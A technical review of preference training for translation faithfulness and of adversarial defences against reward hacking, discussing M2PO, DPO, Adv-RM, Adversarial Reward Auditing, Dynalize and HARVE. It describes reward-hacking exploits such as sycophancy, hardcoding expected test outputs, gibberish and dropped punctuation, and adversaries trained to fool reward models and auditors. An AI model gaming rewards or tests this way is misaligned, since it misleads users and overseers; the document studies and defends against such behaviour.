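$$\pi_l(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

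With $\beta = 0.1$, if the target model should make an error a thousand times less often, that error would appear only about twice as often among the rejected answers as in the model's normal output. By this standard, a dataset in which every rejected answer is a mined negative contains far too many errors of one kind. But the formula describes where training ends up with ideal data, not how many examples a model needs to get there, so mining could still be useful when the dataset is small and the errors are rare.

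*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li et al., 2025) gives the strongest evidence against using difficult pairs. It measures difficulty by training models on one half of a dataset and calculating the DPO loss on the other half, so a difficult pair is one that a model still tends to rank wrongly after learning from similar data. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, training on the difficult pairs reduced the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by a reward model, by 9.4%. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the data gave better results than using all of it.

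To test whether wrong labels explained the drop in performance, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in one dataset. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, which suggests that most of the labels were not wrong. But the test could miss a more even mixture of right and wrong labels. If half of the labels had been wrong, reversing them all would still have left half wrong.

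Their preferred explanation is that difficult pairs are too hard for a model to learn from. They tested three sizes of the same model family, training each on the easiest pairs up to different cutoffs. The best cutoff rose from 64% of the data for the model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for the one with 14 billion. The same mined negatives could therefore help a large translation model and harm a small one. This is relevant to Lu and colleagues' work on mathematics, because they train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on flawed solutions from a larger one.

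Filtering by this kind of difficulty could also remove the pairs that a biased model most needs. In the two-feature example, a model trained only on ordinary pairs has a loss of 0.11 on an ordinary pair and 0.83 on a mined one, so a filter would discard the mined pair as too difficult. Yet the model can learn it easily once mined pairs make up enough of the training data. A developer could test whether mined pairs are too hard or just unfamiliar by training on a few hundred whose labels people have checked, then measuring the loss on other checked pairs. If the loss falls, the model can learn the distinction, and filtering out such pairs would preserve its blind spot.

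## Do mined negatives make models more faithful?

Nobody has published a direct test in translation. The October 2025 preprint of *M2PO* used mined negatives and produced a more faithful model, but Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison model without mined negatives. The ACL 2026 version has better experiments but no mining step. Its experiments show whether a faithfulness check improves the labels, which is a related question.

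### The preprint's result

Wang and colleagues trained ALMA-7B, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it in ten directions between English and Czech, German, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian.

| Model | Coverage Score | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-7B | 95.99 | 87.95 |
| ALMA-7B with DPO | 96.33 | 88.17 |
| ALMA-7B with CPO | 96.50 | 90.20 |
| ALMA-7B with *M2PO* | 97.30 | 91.05 |
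| GPT-4o-mini | 97.38 | 90.37 |
| GPT-4o | 98.65 | 91.62 |

*M2PO* raised the Coverage Score by 1.31 points, compared with 0.51 for CPO. Mined negatives may explain some of the difference, but the two models differ in several other ways. The CPO model, ALMA-7B-R, shares its name with the model family Xu and colleagues trained when they introduced CPO, so it probably learned from different translations. *M2PO* also uses a ranking loss and eight pairs per sentence. Some of its candidates came from GPT-4o-mini, which has almost the same Coverage Score as the finished model, so ALMA-7B could have become more faithful simply by imitating GPT-4o-mini.

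The preprint's ablations do not establish whether mined negatives make the model more faithful. Wang and colleagues retrained the model with one component missing at a time, removing the multiple pairs, the model's confidence and each part of the loss, but never the mined negatives or the alignment score. They also reported the results only in XCOMET, so the ablations don't show how removing the other components affected faithfulness.

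### The ACL 2026 comparison

For the ACL version, Wang and colleagues trained two newer models and tested them on WMT23 in six directions between English and Chinese, German or Japanese. This comparison is fairer because every method starts from the same base model. CPO and LiPO, which learns from a ranked list of candidates, both use KIWI-XXL alone to rank the translations. The imitation baseline trains on the top-ranked translation and uses no rejected answers.

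| Training | GemmaX2-28-9B: Coverage | XCOMET | Qwen3-4B: Coverage | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 87.16 | 95.72 | 85.16 |
| Imitation | 96.81 | 87.79 | 96.76 | 86.20 |
| LiPO | 97.08 | 87.97 | not tested | not tested |
| CPO | 97.13 | 88.59 | 96.94 | 86.57 |
| *M2PO* | 97.87 | 89.67 | 97.50 | 87.14 |

*M2PO* has a small but consistent advantage over CPO in Coverage. It scored higher in all 30 combinations of model, test set and translation direction, across both models and three test sets (WMT23, WMT24 and FLORES-200). These results are not independent, though, because the same few trained models produced all the translations.

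A good part of the improvement doesn't require rejected translations. Imitating the top-ranked candidate gave GemmaX2-28-9B 0.72 of its 1.78-point gain. When Wang and colleagues had it imitate human translations instead, Coverage reached 97.06, almost the same as with CPO. So when KIWI-XXL supplies the labels, learning from rejected translations seems to add little to faithfulness beyond what good examples do alone. It improves XCOMET more, with CPO scoring 0.87 points higher than imitating human translations.

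The clearest difference is in partial errors, which Wang and colleagues define as translations with a Coverage Score between 30 and 80. These made up 7.6% of the base model's output, 6.2% after imitation, 6.1% after CPO and 3.0% after *M2PO*. WMT23 has about 9,300 sentences in these directions, so CPO produced roughly 570 partial errors and *M2PO* 280, a difference far too large to come from chance in the choice of test sentences.

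However, this count depends on the accuracy of the Coverage Score. Of the three translations that Wang and colleagues published as examples of partial errors, two score 85 (the untranslated "evacuated" and the "cold chicken"), so they would count as faithful. Only the recycling notice, at 75, falls in the range for partial errors. The real share of partial errors may be higher for every model in the comparison.

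### What the faithfulness classifier adds

*M2PO* differs from CPO in several ways, so the comparison above doesn't show which difference reduced the errors. To test the four-level classifier, Wang and colleagues set its coefficient to 1 for every translation and retrained. Coverage fell from 97.87 to 96.99 and XCOMET from 89.67 to 89.28.

The components evidently depend on one another, so the 0.88-point drop from removing the classifier doesn't mean that the classifier accounts for about half of the 1.78-point gain over the base model. The score fell by 0.81 points without the model's confidence, 0.72 without the ranking loss, 1.11 without the pairwise loss and 0.45 without the extra pairs. Together with the drop for the classifier, these add up to 3.97 points, more than twice the total gain.

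Repeating the comparison in other settings provides better evidence. Wang and colleagues replaced KIWI-XXL with MetricX-24-XXL, built a pipeline without commercial models, and tried two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and GSPO. In both, the model writes eight translations, and training favours those that score above their average.

| Setting | Coverage without the check | With the check | Rise |
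|---|---|---|---|
| *M2PO* with KIWI-XXL | 96.99 | 97.87 | 0.88 |
| *M2PO* with MetricX-24-XXL | 97.35 | 97.72 | 0.37 |
| *M2PO* without commercial models | 96.83 | 97.37 | 0.54 |
| GRPO with KIWI-XXL | 97.14 | 97.55 | 0.41 |
| GSPO with KIWI-XXL | 97.35 | 97.76 | 0.41 |

Coverage rose in all five, so a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation. For GRPO and GSPO, the model's confidence was added to the reward along with the classifier, so those two rows don't isolate the classifier's effect. Changing the estimator may be a simpler remedy. In the second row, switching from KIWI-XXL to MetricX-24-XXL raised Coverage by 0.36 points without any classifier, so part of what the classifier corrects is a weakness specific to KIWI-XXL.

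The ACL version comes closest to testing hard negatives when it compares one pair per sentence with four. The additional pairs come from nearer the middle of the ranking and are harder.

| Coverage Score | One pair | Four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Without the classifier | 97.13 | 96.99 |
| With the classifier | 97.42 | 97.87 |

The harder pairs raised Coverage by 0.45 points when the classifier was used and lowered it by 0.14 when it wasn't. We would expect this if hard pairs help only when their labels are right, because KIWI-XXL is least reliable in the middle of the range. The comparison isn't clean, since the model in the top left corner is ordinary CPO and also lacks the ranking loss and the model's confidence. The drop of 0.14 is also too small to be strong evidence.

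### Does training on KIWI-XXL alone do harm?

All of these models became more faithful after training on KIWI-XXL's scores, so its blind spot was not severe enough to make them less faithful. Coverage rose from the base model's 96.09 to 97.13 with CPO and to 96.99 with *M2PO* without the classifier. It rose to 97.14 and 97.35 with the two reinforcement learning methods, which should be more exposed to reward hacking because the model keeps producing new translations for KIWI-XXL to score. These gains were still smaller than those with the classifier's check.

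The comparison of CPO with *M2PO* without the classifier looks more worrying, because XCOMET rose by 0.69 points while Coverage fell by 0.14. This could mean that the model became more fluent but less faithful. But in the pipeline without commercial models, the same change raised XCOMET by 0.31 points and Coverage by 0.09.

Neither change in Coverage proves anything. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, but a rough calculation shows how much the scores could vary with the choice of test sentences. Suppose that 6% of a model's translations score about 65 and the rest about 99, which gives an average of 97. The standard deviation is then

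$$(99-65)\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94} \approx 8$$

Each direction has about 2,000 test sentences, except the two with German, which have about 550. Averaged over the six directions, a model's Coverage Score has a standard error of about 0.10 points. The difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.14 points, or somewhat less because both translate the same sentences. The changes of −0.14 and +0.09 are no larger than this standard error, while the classifier's effect of 0.88 is about six times as large as it.

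Results also vary between training runs of the same method, and only repeated runs can measure by how much. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs, but their tables may include one by accident. The version without the model's confidence appears twice, with a Coverage Score of 97.06 and an XCOMET score of 89.24 in one table, and 96.98 and 89.44 in another. If these are two runs of the same setup, Coverage differed by 0.08 points and XCOMET by 0.20 through run-to-run variation alone. One repetition is too few for a reliable estimate, but it's another reason to ignore differences of a tenth of a point.

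### The human evaluation

The Coverage Score comes from a language model, so it matters whether people agree with it. Wang and colleagues had experts assess 450 WMT23 items, 150 each from English into Chinese, German and Japanese, without telling them which system produced each translation. The experts rated quality from 0 to 5 and graded faithfulness with the classifier's four labels.

| System | Average quality | Full matches |
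|---|---|---|
| GemmaX2-28-9B | 3.53 | 72.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.33 | 87.11% |
| GemmaX2-28-9B after *M2PO* | 4.37 | 89.11% |

The percentages correspond to 327 full matches for the base model, 392 for GPT-4o-mini and 401 for *M2PO*. *M2PO*'s gain of 74 faithful translations over its base model is strong evidence that the whole procedure works. Its lead of nine over GPT-4o-mini could easily be chance. The average quality rating rose most in Japanese, from 3.04 to 4.67, and by less than half a point in Chinese and German.

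But the experts did not rate any translations from the CPO model, so their judgements can't show whether *M2PO* is more faithful than ordinary preference training, let alone whether the classifier or the harder pairs caused any improvement. Rating the CPO model's translations of the same 450 items would have allowed a direct comparison.

The choice of items may also favour *M2PO*. Wang and colleagues made sure the sample included translations with middling Coverage Scores. If they selected these using the base model's scores, some of the base model's errors would be due to chance, and another system would be unlikely to repeat them.

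### Training on word alignment

The same problem is more serious in the 2024 study by Wu and colleagues. They trained ALMA-13B with DPO on about 20,000 pairs labelled with WSPAlign. They tested the result on the sentences where ALMA-13B had its lowest COMET scores in each of ten translation directions, and asked GPT-4 for a coverage percentage.

| Hardest sentences per direction | ALMA-13B | After training | Rise |
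|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88.29 | 93.25 | 4.96 |
| 200 | 91.92 | 94.55 | 2.63 |
| 500 | 95.30 | 96.54 | 1.24 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the easier sentences in the larger sets, which leave less to fix. Choosing the sentences that ALMA-13B translated worst would produce the same pattern. In one of their examples, ALMA-13B repeats the Chinese word for "fastening" over and over. Such a sentence is almost certain to be among the 100 worst, and almost any other model would do better on it. Retraining ALMA-13B on unrelated pairs and testing it on the same sentences would show how much of the gain comes from this selection. Chinese to English, where coverage rose from 63.08 to 80.23, accounts for more than a third of the average gain on the 100 hardest sentences.

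Three volunteers then compared the models on those 100 Chinese sentences. The share of translations without omissions rose from 56% to 80%, and the share without hallucinations rose from 64% to about 76%. The improvement looks real, but the sentences came from the translation direction with by far the largest gain, and the original model had done badly on them.

On the full test set, the gain in faithfulness came with a drop in general quality. COMET fell in all five directions out of English, by between 0.57 points (Chinese) and 1.47 (Icelandic), and rose by at most 0.35 in the five directions into English. The average over all ten fell by 0.32, from 85.58 to 85.26, which contradicts Wu and colleagues' conclusion that general quality did not fall by 0.25 points or more. The averages they print (76.83 and 76.59) are much lower and do not match their own columns.

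The experiments do not isolate the effect of the choice of negatives, because Wu and colleagues never ran DPO with a different set of rejected translations. They did compare DPO with imitating only the chosen translations and with imitating only the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen translations worked about as well as DPO on the hard sentences, at least in BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation. On the easy sentences, imitation of the chosen translations did much worse. The rejected translations seem to have protected the model's general ability more than they taught it to avoid omissions.

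### Summaries with errors added on purpose

Only one of these studies changes the negatives while leaving the rest of the training nearly the same. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small models to summarise news articles, with a correct summary as the chosen answer and a corrupted copy of it as the rejected one. They made two kinds of change, replacing names and figures with false ones and having a language model paraphrase sentences while adding unsupported details. Light corruption affected one sentence of the summary, and heavy corruption at least half.

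Faithfulness here is the share of a summary's statements that the article supports, as judged by GPT-4o. The results below are for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None added | 0.73 |
| False names and figures | 0.71 |
| False names and figures, heavy paraphrasing | 0.71 |
| False names and figures, light paraphrasing | 0.77 |
| False names and figures, light and heavy paraphrasing | 0.74 |

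The best negatives contained both kinds of error but stayed close to the correct summary. Lakara and colleagues argue that heavy corruption also changes the style, so the model can tell the two summaries apart without checking any facts. The result supports the main idea behind hard negatives and fits Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' finding that moderately bad translations make the best rejected answers. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one very small model. The score of 0.77 also has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the gap of 0.06 between light and heavy corruption could be partly noise.

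The negatives are also artificial, so they may not resemble the model's own mistakes, and they were not selected for being overrated by a quality estimator.

Larger models gained less from the rejected summaries.

| Parameters | Before training | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
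| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For models with 3 billion parameters or more, DPO was no more faithful than imitation, perhaps because these models had few errors left to correct. (For the smallest model, a second table lists imitation at 0.75, which halves DPO's advantage.) The pattern does not hold for *M2PO*, whose advantage over imitation in Coverage was 0.74 points for the model with 4 billion parameters and 1.06 for the one with 9 billion. Those two models belong to different families, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it does show that preference training can still help a larger model.

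Lakara and colleagues also found that one rejected summary per article worked better than three for the smaller models. They interpret this as "less is more", which seems to conflict with the benefit of multiple pairs in *M2PO*. But their three rejected summaries were corrupted to different degrees, including heavily, and heavy corruption had already performed poorly on its own. The severity of the errors, rather than the number of rejected summaries, may explain the worse results.

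### Mined errors in mathematics

Besides the preprint, only the mathematical study trains on negatives mined because they look convincing. Lu and colleagues tested their method on models from three families, each with about 1.5 billion parameters. They report that the trained models did better than both the base models and a baseline they call "random-uniform DPO" on GSM8K and MATH, two collections of mathematics problems. They say the gains over unweighted DPO were concentrated on problems where a solution comes close to the right number but contradicts itself.

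Judging by its name, the baseline probably uses random pairs and weights them equally. The full method changes both the pairs and the weights, so we can't credit its advantage over this baseline to mining alone.

The weights matter here because they partly work against the mining. Before adjusting them within each training batch, Lu and colleagues calculate the weight of a solution as

$$w = \text{wrongness} + (1 - c) + \frac{\text{perplexity}}{100}$$

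where $c$ is the model's confidence in the final answer, and perplexity measures how unlikely the model finds the whole solution. The mining step looks for solutions that the model writes with confidence, but this formula gives more weight to those it finds doubtful. Perplexity has the largest influence. It typically ranges from 5 to 150, so it can change the weight by 1.45, while wrongness can change it by only 0.4 among the mined solutions.

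The solution to the notebook problem has a wrongness of 0.37. Lu and colleagues compute $c$ as $p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the final answer. If the model gave the answer a probability of 0.9 and the solution a perplexity of 5, the weight would be 0.95. With a probability of 0.1 and a perplexity of 100, it would be 2.28. The same mistake would count more than twice as much in training when the model was unsure of it, although mining is meant to correct confident mistakes.

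## Does training against an adversary close the blind spot?

Mining with two scores can only select from what a translation model writes, and some of an estimator's failures are too rare to appear there. To find them, developers can train an adversary, a model rewarded for writing answers that the estimator rates highly and a second check rates poorly.

The October 2025 preprint of *M2PO* drew on 321,440 candidate translations. Suppose one translation in ten million contains an exploit, a feature that raises the score without improving the answer. The expected number in that pool is 0.03, so mining would almost certainly miss it. Reinforcement learning can make it common. DPO is derived from a formula for the best policy, in which an answer's probability grows in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with the exploit that scores one point more than ordinary answers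 becomes $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to them. A thousand samples from the trained model would then contain about two examples. If the exploit raised the score by 1.5 points, it would appear in about a quarter of the samples.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model has already written, so it reaches rare exploits gradually. If leaving out one comma raises the score slightly, the model leaves out more, and after enough steps it may write without any punctuation. He and colleagues' translation models accidentally became adversaries of this kind when they learned to add invented rules for responsible drinking.

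### From artificial errors to a trained opponent

Translation researchers first looked for such failures without training an adversary. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) sampled many translations of each sentence and selected the one COMET scored highest, using the other samples as references. The selected translations showed that COMET was not sensitive enough to errors in numbers and names. They then retrained COMET on artificial examples of these errors, but this did not fully remove the weakness.

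MetricX-24 was also trained on artificial examples of bad translations, including fluent translations unrelated to the source and translations with missing content. This made the metric more robust on a test set of similar errors. However, MetricX-24-XXL still ranked the recycling notice translations wrongly, so the added examples did not make it reliable on every small omission.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to write wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, rewarding it when a verifier accepted them. They then trained the verifier on these solutions, and over several rounds it became harder to fool. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could be sure which solutions were wrong. Translations and chat answers have no answer key, so later work had to find a substitute.

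### Adv-RM

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model instead of an answer key. Their method, Adv-RM, trains the adversary with this reward:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the score from the reward model under attack, and $R_2$ is the score from the second one. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average $R_1$ score of an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt, and the constant $C$ gives any answer below the threshold a lower reward than any answer above it. This turns mining into a training objective, with $T(x)$ as the minimum quality score and $R_2$ as the faithfulness check.

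The weight $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12, so the adversary gains far more from lowering $R_2$ than from raising $R_1$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. An answer with $R_1 = 0.5$ and $R_2 = -2$ gets a reward of 20.5, while one with $R_1 = 2$ and $R_2 = -1$ gets 12. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two scores equal weight, the share of successful attacks fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero.

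They attacked three of the strongest reward models of the time. In each test, human annotators judged 50 pairs in which the reward model preferred the attacking answer. The table shows how often the annotators disagreed with the reward model.

| Reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary reinforcement learning, run too long | Replacing words with synonyms | Exploit that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
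| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% | No punctuation |

Ordinary reinforcement learning also raised the reward, but it mostly produced good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. The second score directs the adversary towards bad answers.

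The comparison does not include mining, but another experiment suggests why mining could work poorly. Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same labels in a different order, then measured whether disagreement between them predicted low quality. Disagreement was nearly useless for an ordinary model's answers, where its correlation with quality was −0.05, but the correlation was −0.70 for the adversary's answers. Selecting ordinary translations on which two similar estimators disagree might therefore collect mostly noise. Comparing the estimator with a word aligner or a faithfulness classifier should work better because these tools measure something different.

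The exploits in the table are much cruder than the omission in translation B because the objective rewards the adversary for every further drop in $R_2$, with nothing to limit it to partial errors. A version for translation would need a minimum faithfulness score, similar to the upper limit on wrongness that Lu and colleagues used to exclude hopeless solutions.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 preference pairs to the original data and retrained the model from scratch. In each pair, the rejected answer came from the adversary, and the chosen answer was an ordinary one with an above-average score. They then trained a new adversary against the new reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

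Policies could then train two to three times as long before their quality declined. In the simulated setting, where another reward model was used in place of human judgement, the best quality they reached rose only slightly, so adversarial training mainly delayed reward hacking. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversary's answers were too similar. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

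Adv-RM also cannot find answers that both reward models overrate. In translation, XCOMET would be a poor second score for attacking KIWI-XXL, because the two are closely related.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate detector. It calls the adversary the Hacker and the detector the Auditor. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's last internal layer, the list of numbers from which that model computes its score. The Auditor uses these numbers, which can differ greatly between two answers with the same score, to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer deserves its reward.

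The Hacker's reward is $R + 0.5 \log A$, where $A$ is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, with a penalty for drifting too far from the Hacker's starting point. An answer loses 0.05 points when $A$ is 90% and 1.15 when it is 10%, so the Hacker learns to write answers that score highly and also pass the Auditor.

**Selecting negatives.** The Auditor's positive examples are preferred answers from the original preference data. Its negative examples come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good. To avoid training on false negatives, Beigi and colleagues score each one:

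$$S = (1 - C)\,G, \qquad G = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{R(y_h) - R(y_w)}{|R(y_w) - R(y_l)|}\right)$$

Here $y_h$ is the Hacker's answer, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. $G$ measures how far the reward for the Hacker's answer exceeds the reward for the preferred answer. $C$ is the cosine similarity between two directions in the reward model's internal layer, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. A high $S$ means the Hacker's answer received a very high reward without resembling the preferred answer.

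This score could miss the errors that matter most in translation. Take A as the preferred translation of the hospital notice, the clumsy D as the rejected one, and B, which omits the emergency department, as the Hacker's answer. Their earlier quality scores were 84 for A, 48 for D and 88 for B, so $G$ is 4/36, or 0.11. Suppose the internal layer recorded only fluency and faithfulness, and that A differs from D by (2, 0) and B from D by (2, −1). These differences have a cosine similarity of 0.89, because B, like A, is more fluent than D. $S$ is therefore only 0.012. Translation C, which invents building work, scores 80, less than A, so its $S$ is zero however serious the invention is.

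Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures that point in the preferred direction. Their tests also show that a developer could leave out $C$ with only a small increase in sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees). The final model's sycophancy rate was 36.4% with the full score, 38.1% with $G$ alone, and 40.3% with no filter, so false negatives did a little harm.

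A detector that trains only on the Hacker's latest answers can lose its ability to detect earlier ones. Beigi and colleagues therefore keep a replay buffer of up to 1,000 past answers that had a high $S$ and that the Auditor misclassified as genuine. They mix these with new answers in each training batch and, when the buffer is full, remove examples that the Auditor now detects easily. Reducing the buffer to 250 answers raised the final sycophancy rate to 40.7%, while doubling it to 2,000 made almost no difference.

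**Gating the reward.** Once the contest is over, a new policy trains on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma = 2$ for sycophancy. An answer with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward, and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps about 4%. The formula multiplies two scores, like the static score in the ACL version of *M2PO*. It requires rewards that are never negative, because multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

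The Llama-3.1-8B results allow a comparison between repairing the reward model and gating it. Code gaming means passing visible tests by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
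| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| InFoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 36.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Gated reward | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised sycophancy by 33.5 points. Adv-RM prevented 60% of that rise, retraining on the Hacker's answers prevented 73%, and gating prevented 93%. Beigi and colleagues suggest that Adv-RM did worse because its two reward models learned the same bias towards agreement from the same data. But retraining on the Hacker's answers reduced sycophancy barely more than InFoRM, which compresses the reward model's internal representation and uses no adversary. Retraining outperformed InFoRM mainly in helpfulness.

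Beigi and colleagues' explanation for why gating works is less convincing. They say that retraining is a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor monitors answers continuously. But they freeze the Auditor before training the final policy, so it is as fixed as a retrained reward model. Its advantage must come from something else, such as its access to the internal layer, its many rounds against the Hacker, or the multiplication, which can remove almost all of an exploit's reward. They did not test these separately.

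### Retraining on exploits that researchers had already listed

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, report the clearest failure of retraining. They trained a language model to write counselling replies, using a reward model that predicts which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. The reward rose throughout training, but the language model's score on MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated therapy conversations from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. By then, about 60% of replies to test prompts began with "Okay".

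Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies with their rewards and describes any bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model then checks every new reply and subtracts half a point for each listed habit it finds. The process found 20 habits, such as asking several questions at once and explaining at length why an exercise works. With these penalties, the final MindEval score was 3.80.

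Baldo and colleagues used this list to build about 15,000 pairs for retraining, which they added to the original training set of about 30,000. In each pair, the rejected reply showed at least one of the habits. The chosen reply to the same prompt showed none, and its score from the original reward model was in the top quarter.

The retrained reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before retraining. When a new policy trained on it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

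Dynalize found 15 habits with the new reward model, some of which overlap with the first 20. Stacked questions appear on both lists under the same name, and about five other entries closely resemble old ones, such as restating the patient's words before asking a question. Baldo and colleagues describe the new habits as mostly different from the old ones, but this overlap makes the difference less clear. Retraining thus left some old exploits in place and allowed new ones. Baldo and colleagues do not report a second run with the original reward model, which would show how much the list changes by chance.

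One of the new habits was replying with a curt fragment such as "Night." Many of the old habits made replies longer, so the added pairs may have trained the reward model to favor shorter ones. This resembles the two-feature example, in which training only on mined pairs gave fluency a negative weight. Baldo and colleagues could also have preserved other flaws by requiring preferred replies to score well on the original reward model, since such replies could easily contain exploits that nobody had listed.

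### Editing the reward model

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change a reward model without training it. Their method works on reward models whose last step is linear, which means that the score is $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the internal representation of an answer and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. They collect pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed answer to a good one and calculate the average difference between the two representations. This gives a direction for each type of flaw. They then subtract the part of $w$ that lies along those directions:

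$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

$P$ projects $w$ onto the directions of the flaws, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

In the two-feature example, one step on ordinary pairs gave fluency and faithfulness weights of (1, 0.25), and the model scored the flawed answer in the mined pair 0.25 higher than the good one. The flawed answer differs from the good one by (0.5, −1). Removing this direction completely from the weights, with $\alpha = 1$, changes them to (0.9, 0.45), and the two answers tie. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the weights become (0.875, 0.5) and the good answer wins by 0.06, while the gap on the ordinary pair shrinks only from 2.13 to 2. This may explain why the best value of $\alpha$ was above 1 for all eight reward models that Liu and colleagues tested.

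Their test pairs are closer to partial errors than Adv-RM's exploits are. GPT-5-mini rewrote good answers to legal and policy questions to include one specific flaw, while keeping their length and structure. In one type of pair, the flaw is that necessary caveats are missing, much like the emergency department exception missing from B. A reward model with 3 billion parameters scored the answer with the caveats higher in only 21% of these pairs.

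Liu and colleagues report that the edit raised accuracy on the targeted flaws by an average of 21.1 points and beat the better of two fine-tuned versions by 13.7 points. The scores in their main table imply larger differences, of about 24 and 17 points. On the other flaws, the average gain in the table is only about 1 point, and three of the eight models got worse, although the paper reports that all eight improved. Fine-tuning helped less with the targeted flaws but gained about 2 points on the others. Liu and colleagues did not use the edited models to train a policy, so a policy might quickly find other exploits, as it did in the counselling study.

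### When does a repair generalise?

Training against one exploit seems to help with similar ones. When Beigi and colleagues trained the Auditor on sycophancy and tested it on answers padded for length, or the reverse, its detection score (AUC) was 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is almost as high as its scores on the type of exploit it was trained on. When they trained it on either of these and tested it on code gaming, or the reverse, the score fell to between 0.55 and 0.62.

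They nevertheless report that gating with an Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. This is weak evidence of transfer, because gated training also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The baseline figures suggest that the test used Llama-2-7B, and such a penalty alone reduced that model's code gaming to 47.9%.

Training on several kinds of attack gives broader protection. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared defences for search models and reward models against attacks that included misspellings, word substitutions and inserted unrelated sentences. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, and models that resisted word substitutions could still give higher scores to texts with inserted sentences. Combining training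 methods could protect a model better than any single method, even against the attack that method was designed for. Reward models trained this way also reduced reward hacking in the policies that learned from them.

Tamber and colleagues insert a random sentence into an answer and penalise the model if the score goes up. This approach suits training against invented content in translation because it requires no judge. An unrelated sentence cannot improve a translation, so the label is almost always right. But an inserted sentence is a much more obvious error than an invented phrase such as "because of building work", and a model that learns to reject inserted sentences may still miss such phrases.

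Adversarial examples can also displace ordinary ones. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions either normally or to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources. Bukharin and colleagues similarly found that adding more than about 1,000 pairs made their policies worse.

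These results suggest that retraining generalises when new failures resemble the old ones in the model's internal representations and when the data combines several kinds of failure with plenty of ordinary pairs. It tends to fix only the failures already found if the rejected answers share an incidental feature, such as length, or if the chosen answers carry over the old model's other preferences. An estimator retrained on translations with missing clauses would probably get better at detecting other missing clauses, including the exception in the hospital notice, but there is less reason to expect it to detect an untranslated word.

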